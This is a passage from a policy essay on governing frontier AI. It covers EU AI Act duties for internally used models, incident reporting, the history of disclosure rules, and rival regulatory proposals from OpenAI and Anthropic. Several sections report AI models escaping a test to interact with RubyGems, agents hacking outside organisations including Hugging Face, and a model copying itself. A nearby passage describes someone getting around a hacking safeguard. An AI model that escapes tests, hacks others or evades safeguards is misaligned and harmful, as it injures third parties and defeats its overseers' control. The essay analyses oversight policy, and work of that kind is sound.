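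The period starts when the company learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The incident can fall far short of a catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face, which California's disaster agency said fell below its threshold, fits the second row well.

### A model that never leaves an American lab

Tern might train a model in California, use it there for AI research and never offer it to anyone in Europe. Under Commission guidelines quoted by PPC Land, a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run", the first and largest stage of training. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply from that point until the model is retired (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

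This seems to include Tern's model, but it only settles how long the duties last for a model that the Act covers. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) quotes an explanatory recital in the Act, under which the duties should apply "once the general-purpose AI models are placed on the market". The recital also excludes models that a company uses before then "for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping activities".

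On this reading, the Act imposes no duties on Tern for this model. But if Tern uses the model internally from March and puts it on the EU market in September, its duties reach back to the start of training, whereas they may never have existed if it decides in September to keep the model internal. A regulator who wanted to act in the summer wouldn't know whether Tern had any duties.

Two arguments could support a wider scope. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* suggests that a broad reading of "placing on the market" could include internal use. The word "research" is also ambiguous, because it may mean research on a model or research that a model does for the company. If Tern's model writes code for products that Tern sells, research is not its sole purpose.

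The narrow reading seems more convincing, at least for a model with no connection to Europe. The Act does cover AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and Tern may have built its model into one. But the duties on systemic risk apply to models, not systems, and Tern is using its system in California.

The AI Office might still learn something about the secret model. If Tern sold an older model in Europe, it would have to forecast in its framework when it would reach the next tier, and describe in the older model's report how more advanced models might differ. A forecast of March, for example, would be a useful warning. If Tern sold nothing in Europe, the AI Office would receive nothing, whereas California might at least get a confidential summary of the risk from internal use.

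The EU hasn't always had early access even to models that a company shares with outsiders. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported such a delay in September.

### The AI Futures assessment

In its post, the AI Futures team calls the Code "a win for humanity" and an incremental but important step. Its main reason is that companies will have to make rushed decisions once AI can automate research. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has only weeks to decide whether to trust a system it doesn't understand. A company that has already chosen its thresholds and the evidence it wants to see is less likely to choose whatever suits it at the time.

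The post points out that no company's framework then in force covered all four risks that the Code requires companies to address. It welcomes the requirement to use outside evaluators, partly because companies will then know whom to call in an emergency. It considers the companies' forecasts a big gain for officials, since almost nobody can predict AI progress better than people inside the labs. Incident reports could reveal events that nobody outside the company would notice, such as a model escaping and copying itself.

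The authors also hope that the repeated requirement to be "at least state-of-the-art" will let the EU make other companies follow when one improves its practices. Several leading companies have since weakened their promises to pause development, so industry practice can also get worse. The Code partly guards against this by defining the state of the art as the forefront of research and governance, not just what companies usually do, but the AI Office would still have to insist on that definition.

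The post's most serious reservation is that Europe will lose its influence just when it needs it. As models become more expensive to run and more useful for research, companies may keep the best ones for themselves. They would then send fewer reports to the AI Office, care less about European customers and have little revenue to fine. A company might refuse to pay or leave the EU altogether. The authors conclude that only the labs' home governments can keep enforcing rules until AGI arrives.

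That argument is strong for a company that can live on investors' money, but it depends on how long companies can do without customers. Europe has influence over them for as long as they need customers. The post also argues that some benefits would outlast that influence, because companies would keep their safety teams and have documents ready if the US government suddenly asked for them.

The authors also complain that European officials would probably know nothing about a dangerous internal deployment, that employees get no new whistleblower protections, and that companies don't have to publish their frameworks and model reports. The authors call on companies to publish these documents anyway and justify any redactions, and they want future laws to require this.

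### Enforcement so far

The AI Office has had little time and few people. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before the Office's powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies, or about one company for each person in the unit. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office has also opened one channel for complaints and another for whistleblowers.

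OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act of the attack on Hugging Face, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. But it had failed to file a required report on an earlier incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site where programmers share code. Soares reports that the Commission has admitted that OpenAI did not file this report. Incident reports go to officials, so outsiders would normally have no way to notice that one was missing.

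On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A month later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *AI must remain under human direction*).

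Some lawyers think the research exemption means the Act doesn't cover these tests. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. He described the Act as product legislation, which is a poor fit for harm done by a model that isn't yet a product.

The exemption should be a weaker defence for a model already on sale. It applies to models that a company uses before placing them on the market, and the Code treats a version without safeguards as part of the same model. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was OpenAI's flagship, Sol. If OpenAI was already offering Sol in Europe, the company would find it hard to argue that the attack happened before the Act applied.

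Critics of the AI Office mostly want it to do more. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that information requests alone can't enforce the Act. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the AI Office has enough legal powers but needs political support, money and experts. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, says recalls have limits because a company can say it has fixed the problem or switched to another model. He suggests that regulators spell out what a company must do after an incident, such as cutting its models off from the internet until it has solved the problem.

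### The Code and the six demands

| Demand | Result | Measure that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability reports | Absent for the public; partly met for the regulator | 1.1 requires forecasts of the next tier; 7.7 sets the deadline for the model report at market release |
| Public safety cases | Partly met | 7.2 requires a full justification for the AI Office; 10.2 requires a public summary only where necessary |
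| Outside access to unreleased models | Partly met | Appendix 3.5 requires outside tests before market release, but not for models that stay inside the lab |
| Published specifications | Absent for the public; met for the regulator | 7.1 puts the specification and system prompt in the model report |
| Protection for staff who speak | Slightly met | 8.3 lists not retaliating as one example of a healthy risk culture |
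| Limit on the internal-public gap | Absent | 7.3 only requires a description of how more advanced models may differ |

The Code's wording on staff is broader than California's in one respect, because it refers to "any person" who reports a systemic risk on reasonable grounds, not just employees with certain jobs. But the Code gives this only as an example of how a company might show a healthy culture, so an employee could hardly rely on it after losing a job. The Code leaves the EU's general whistleblower directive in force, which may help staff in Europe more than those in San Francisco.

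The EU could meet the demand for published specifications with very little extra work. Companies already have to write them down for the AI Office, so the Commission would mainly have to require companies to publish them and explain anything they removed.

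## Whether disclosure is enough without power to stop a model

Suppose Tern, the invented lab from earlier sections, publishes a safety case for a model that only its staff use. In it, Tern estimates a one in ten chance that the model will escape this year, but it keeps using the model. Tern would have done everything asked of it under the four measures that Ball and Kokotajlo proposed in 2024, and no official could stop the model. Ball and Kokotajlo assumed that publication would still help because people outside the lab would react and the lab would have to take notice.

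Kokotajlo described on The Cognitive Revolution how public worry about a danger leads a company to respond. The press office needs an answer, so the technical staff spend a couple of days writing one, and critics then ask for a better one. He thought a single paragraph saying that GPT-4 was too dumb to take over the world would have been enough for that model, but that the public would demand more as models improved.

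Ball and Kokotajlo agreed on the measures but not on whether they would be enough. Ball thought nobody could write good rules for the next few years, and that labs should largely govern themselves while better information improved everyone's incentives. Kokotajlo wanted the government to take decisions about frontier AI away from the companies, and saw transparency as preparation for that.

### How publication could change what a lab does

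Outside researchers may find a mistake, as METR did when it noticed the miscounted answer in Anthropic's staff survey. That was an easy case, because METR ended up agreeing that the risk was low and Anthropic didn't have to give anything up.

Staff and the public can also embarrass a company. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, his exit papers contained a secret clause against criticising the company, backed by a threat to take away his vested shares. He refused to sign and talked about it. The story got much more press coverage than he expected, and OpenAI changed its policy and let him keep the shares without any order from a regulator. But a company gives up much less by changing a contract than by pausing its best model. Customers have even less influence over a secret model because it isn't on sale, so they can't boycott it.

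Legislators may act on what companies disclose. Ball and Kokotajlo warned in TIME that a misinformed public could pass "clueless laws", or do nothing when a law was needed. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* says that reports from developers would help policymakers write more targeted rules.

Finally, courts may use the documents as evidence. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that good documentation reduces the legal exposure of responsible developers, and that voluntary commitments are easier to enforce than people assume. This gives careful labs a reason to keep records, but it may discourage careless ones, because a memo showing that a lab knew about a danger would help whoever sued it. Courts also usually award damages after the harm, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe, but they can act earlier by granting an injunction. California's attorney general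 asked for one against OpenAI four months after the attack on Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt.

### What disclosure has done in other industries

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts how California should govern AI. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) looked for lessons in the history of other industries.

Their tobacco case is discouraging. By 1954 an American Cancer Society study had found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. Cigarette companies' own research confirmed the harm, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required one line on the packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for that line instead of a stronger warning, and weak federal rules then overrode tougher state efforts. Lawsuits eventually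 forced the companies to release their internal evidence. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that someone independent has to verify what companies claim. The case shows that good published evidence can lose to a well-funded campaign for decades, but it isn't a clean test of disclosure rules, because no law made the companies publish their research.

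The oil industry is a closer parallel, since the companies held some of the best forecasts. Researchers at ExxonMobil predicted global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company told the public that such projections were speculative. A duty to publish would have exposed the contradiction. But academics had independently made similar projections, so a lack of information was not the only reason some governments were slow to act.

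Pollution registers and food labels are more hopeful examples, because they make companies publish simple numbers. The US Toxics Release Inventory requires factories to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, and a nutrition label gives the sugar and fat in a standard amount of food. Neither bans anything, but both let people compare products or factories, and a company can improve its number by changing a recipe or a process. Safety cases for AI have no common unit, so a reader can't tell which of two models is safer by comparing the labs' arguments about loss of control.

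It is also hard to say how much disclosure helps. Factories' reported releases fell after the register began, but other environmental rules were changing too. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of transparency are often diffuse, indirect and hard to measure.

In the report by Bommasani and colleagues, the only success with a large measured effect is a requirement on the product itself, the seat belt. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the United States required belts in new cars from 1968. The federal road safety agency estimates that they have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over the past four decades. Pesticide makers must also satisfy a regulator that their products are safe, and farming has continued to thrive. The report chose these cases as examples of good regulation, so they don't show how often such rules fail.

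### What pressure has done to AI companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI companies disclose by scoring them on 100 indicators, from the sources of their training data to the effects of their models on the economy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest scores.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Source of the information |
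|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | What companies had already published |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Reports that companies wrote for the index |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | Such reports from some companies; the researchers' own searches for six others |

The rise in 2024 shows that asking companies to disclose more can work. In the seven months after the first edition, the companies scored both times published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, though no law required it.

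Scores fell in 2025 after the earlier gain, partly because the method changed. The researchers changed many indicators, added companies and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several indicators harder to meet. But companies also stopped publishing some information. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, though it remained one of the top scorers. Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14 and Anthropic's by only 5.

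On Wan and colleagues' transparency index, IBM scored 95 out of 100, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. If so, public pressure produces moderate disclosure, and a law is needed to get more or even to maintain the current level. The index also measures only what companies publish, so a lab could score 100 and still run a dangerous model.

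### Three reports before superintelligence

Disclosure without the power to stop a model works only if somebody has time to react. The dates in *AI 2027* give a rough idea of how much time there might be. This report's own calculations assume that the superhuman coder arrives in mid-March 2027 and superintelligence in mid-December, and that the lab reports on the last day of each quarter.

| Report | Main news in the scenario | Time left before superintelligence |
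|---|---|---|
| End of March | A superhuman coder | 8½ months |
| End of June | Research multiplier of 10 | 5½ months |
| End of September | A superhuman AI researcher; multiplier of about 50 | 2½ months |

The fourth report would come two weeks too late. The first would be the most valuable, but by then the lab would have had the coder for only two weeks and might not have finished testing it. A lab that reported every six months would produce only one report, at the end of June. If the reports were the confidential summaries that California, New York and Illinois require, the public would not see them.

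Eight and a half months may be too little time to pass a law and bring it into force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect about 18 months after the legislature passed it. Illinois's law takes effect only six months after the governor's signature, but the audits start a year later. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

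*AI 2027* allows for events running about five times slower or faster than the timetable. At a fifth of the speed, there would be 45 months and 15 quarterly reports, which is enough time for a fairly slow legislature to act. At five times the speed, the whole period would last 55 days, with only about a 60% chance that a report would fall within it.

All this assumes that labs file their reports, which OpenAI failed to do after the RubyGems incident. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* adds that OpenAI hasn't said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June 2026. LawAI thinks unclear definitions may be partly to blame.

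So if AI progresses as fast as in the scenario, a legislature has to decide who may act on an alarming report before it arrives, and give them a power that the report would trigger.

### Two companies' proposals

In July 2025 Anthropic was still proposing disclosure alone. Its *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and system cards. The attorney general could seek penalties for material violations, but nobody could block a model. Companies would have 30 days to correct a violation. At a research multiplier of 10, overall progress would be about 5.5 times as fast, so about five and a half months of ordinary progress could happen in those 30 days. Anthropic argued that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods go out of date within months.

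By June 2026 Anthropic wanted more than transparency. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains why in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In 2023 and 2024 the company expected serious dangers but couldn't tell what form they would take, so a detailed law would probably have missed the important ones. Transparency was meant to provide the evidence for a better law. Amodei argues that the hacking ability of Mythos Preview has now provided it, and that frontier models should have to pass safety tests, as airplanes do. He also points out that Congress can take several years to act, which is a good reason not to wait for more evidence.

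OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the same month. The table compares it with the framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside Amodei's essay.

| | OpenAI, June 2026 | Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISI, before public release of the most capable models | The company, and at least one independent evaluator |
| Power to stop a model | None; CAISI only recommends safeguards | Several options, including a ban on further deployments and limits on models already in use |
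| If the evaluator runs out of time | The company may release the model without penalty | The agency may treat it as a violation |
| Models used only by staff | Periodic outside assessments, with findings sent to CAISI | Public risk reports every six months, covering internal models that are substantially riskier than public ones |
| State laws on the same risks | Federal law replaces them | They stay unless federal law is at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures |

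The third row may matter most in practice, because under OpenAI's plan a shortage of staff at CAISI works in the company's favour. Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that the test therefore binds companies only as far as CAISI can keep up with them. She also thinks the categories companies could redact are "broad enough to absorb almost anything". If Congress overrode the state laws before CAISI had working methods, there would be a period with neither state nor federal protection.

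Under OpenAI's proposal, companies would still have to publish CAISI's findings and how they responded. This goes further than the 2024 package because the public could compare a government assessment with the company's own. It is a serious version of the idea that embarrassment can stop a company from releasing a model even when the government can't veto it.

Anthropic offers several ways to restrain the agency. The agency could be required to go to court for every remedy, with temporary measures in an emergency. It could also be allowed to act only on a short list of violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own view of the risk. This limit would make abuse harder, but the agency couldn't act if an evaluator missed a serious risk. Companies would also have a reason to choose lenient evaluators. Anthropic suggests the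 government could rate evaluators and assign the good ones to companies at random.

Neither OpenAI's proposal nor Anthropic's clearly lets the government stop a lab from using a model internally. OpenAI's federal test comes before public release, so a model that a lab kept for its staff would never undergo it. Anthropic's rules on risk reports count internal use as deployment, but its list of remedies doesn't specify whether the agency could order a lab's own researchers to stop using a model. A law based on Anthropic's proposal should specify this, because in AI 2027, OpenBrain's most dangerous models are already at work inside the company before the public can use them.

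### The order that shut down Fable 5

The US government has used its existing powers to stop a model. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the government ordered it to cut off access to them for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied.

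The government believed that someone had found a way around a safeguard against hacking. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* reports Anthropic's answer that the method exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could find too. Anthropic told MeriTalk that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases by frontier companies. It repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

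The episode supports both sides, because it shows that an administration can act within days, much faster than any legislature, but also that it can do so without published criteria. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) describes an administration using ever more drastic powers over the industry, "and Anthropic in particular", without a coherent strategy. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) adds that the threat of immediate export controls backs the supposedly voluntary federal review of new models.

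The government can therefore block a model informally whether or not Congress gives it formal power to do so, which weakens the argument that requiring only disclosure avoids the risk of abuse. Disclosure would still help to control this power, because outsiders could judge whether the government was treating one company more harshly than others if the evidence behind the order and comparable test results for rival models were public.

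### Who should win when the evidence is unclear

Ball makes the best-developed case for stopping at disclosure. He argues in Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy* that regulation is hard to undo because a law fixes in place the assumptions of the people who wrote it. SB 1047 would have set a legal threshold for training computation that he thinks was out of date before the bill was vetoed. He told 80,000 Hours that his big concern was locking in a bad arrangement and so causing the outcome people wanted to avoid. A mistaken reporting rule does less damage than a mistaken licensing rule. Ball held these views before he left his think tank to build a policy team at OpenAI, a move reported in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

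Ball does change his mind when the evidence changes. He had said in advance that he would take catastrophic risk more seriously if models learned to reflect and correct their own mistakes, and within weeks of OpenAI introducing o1, he concluded that they had. Although he recognized this warning quickly, SB 53, the law he came to support, arrived a year later. Ball found that delay acceptable because he guessed that AI able to transform the economy would arrive between 2029 and 2035. A reader of his essay replied that caution also commits a country to a path if it means doing nothing during a critical period.

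Other people think that even reporting rules go too far, because they burden small companies and expose secrets. The complaint about small companies is weak against the present laws, which put their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It is stronger against compulsory tests and audits, which Khan calls a tollbooth for a start-up trying to reach the frontier. The complaint about secrets is stronger, and Ball partly shares it. He doesn't want everything inside OpenAI to become public, since that could harm national security and reduce the reward for innovation. Redactions can protect some secrets, but they also hide the information critics most need.

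People at the other extreme want to ban superintelligence. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute organised a public statement calling for a prohibition, argued for one in a debate with Ball (Shapira, *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball*). If a single failure could be irreversible, waiting for evidence of harm makes no sense. But a ban also depends on disclosure, because somebody has to know how close each lab is to the banned threshold. It needs an agreed way to measure this too, and Khan points out that no accepted method exists for measuring either loss of control or AI that improves itself.

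The difficulty of measuring risk affects every position. Regulators may approve a dangerous model or block a safe one, and a lab may write a confident safety case that is wrong. The proposals differ in what happens when the evidence is unclear. The lab goes ahead under the 2024 package and OpenAI's plan, but stops under a ban. Under Anthropic's framework, the outcome depends on what an independent evaluator concludes.

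Letting the lab go ahead is tolerable if there will be years of warning, because the public can read the reports and change the law, but it is much harder to defend if there will be only nine months. In that case, government's weak technical skills are a reason to make its power to stop a model narrow and temporary, and to give courts a quick way to overrule it. Under one of Anthropic's options, for example, emergency measures would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them. If Tern published its one-in-ten estimate under such a law and an evaluator agreed, an agency could halt the model for a few weeks while Tern explained to a judge why the risk was worth taking.
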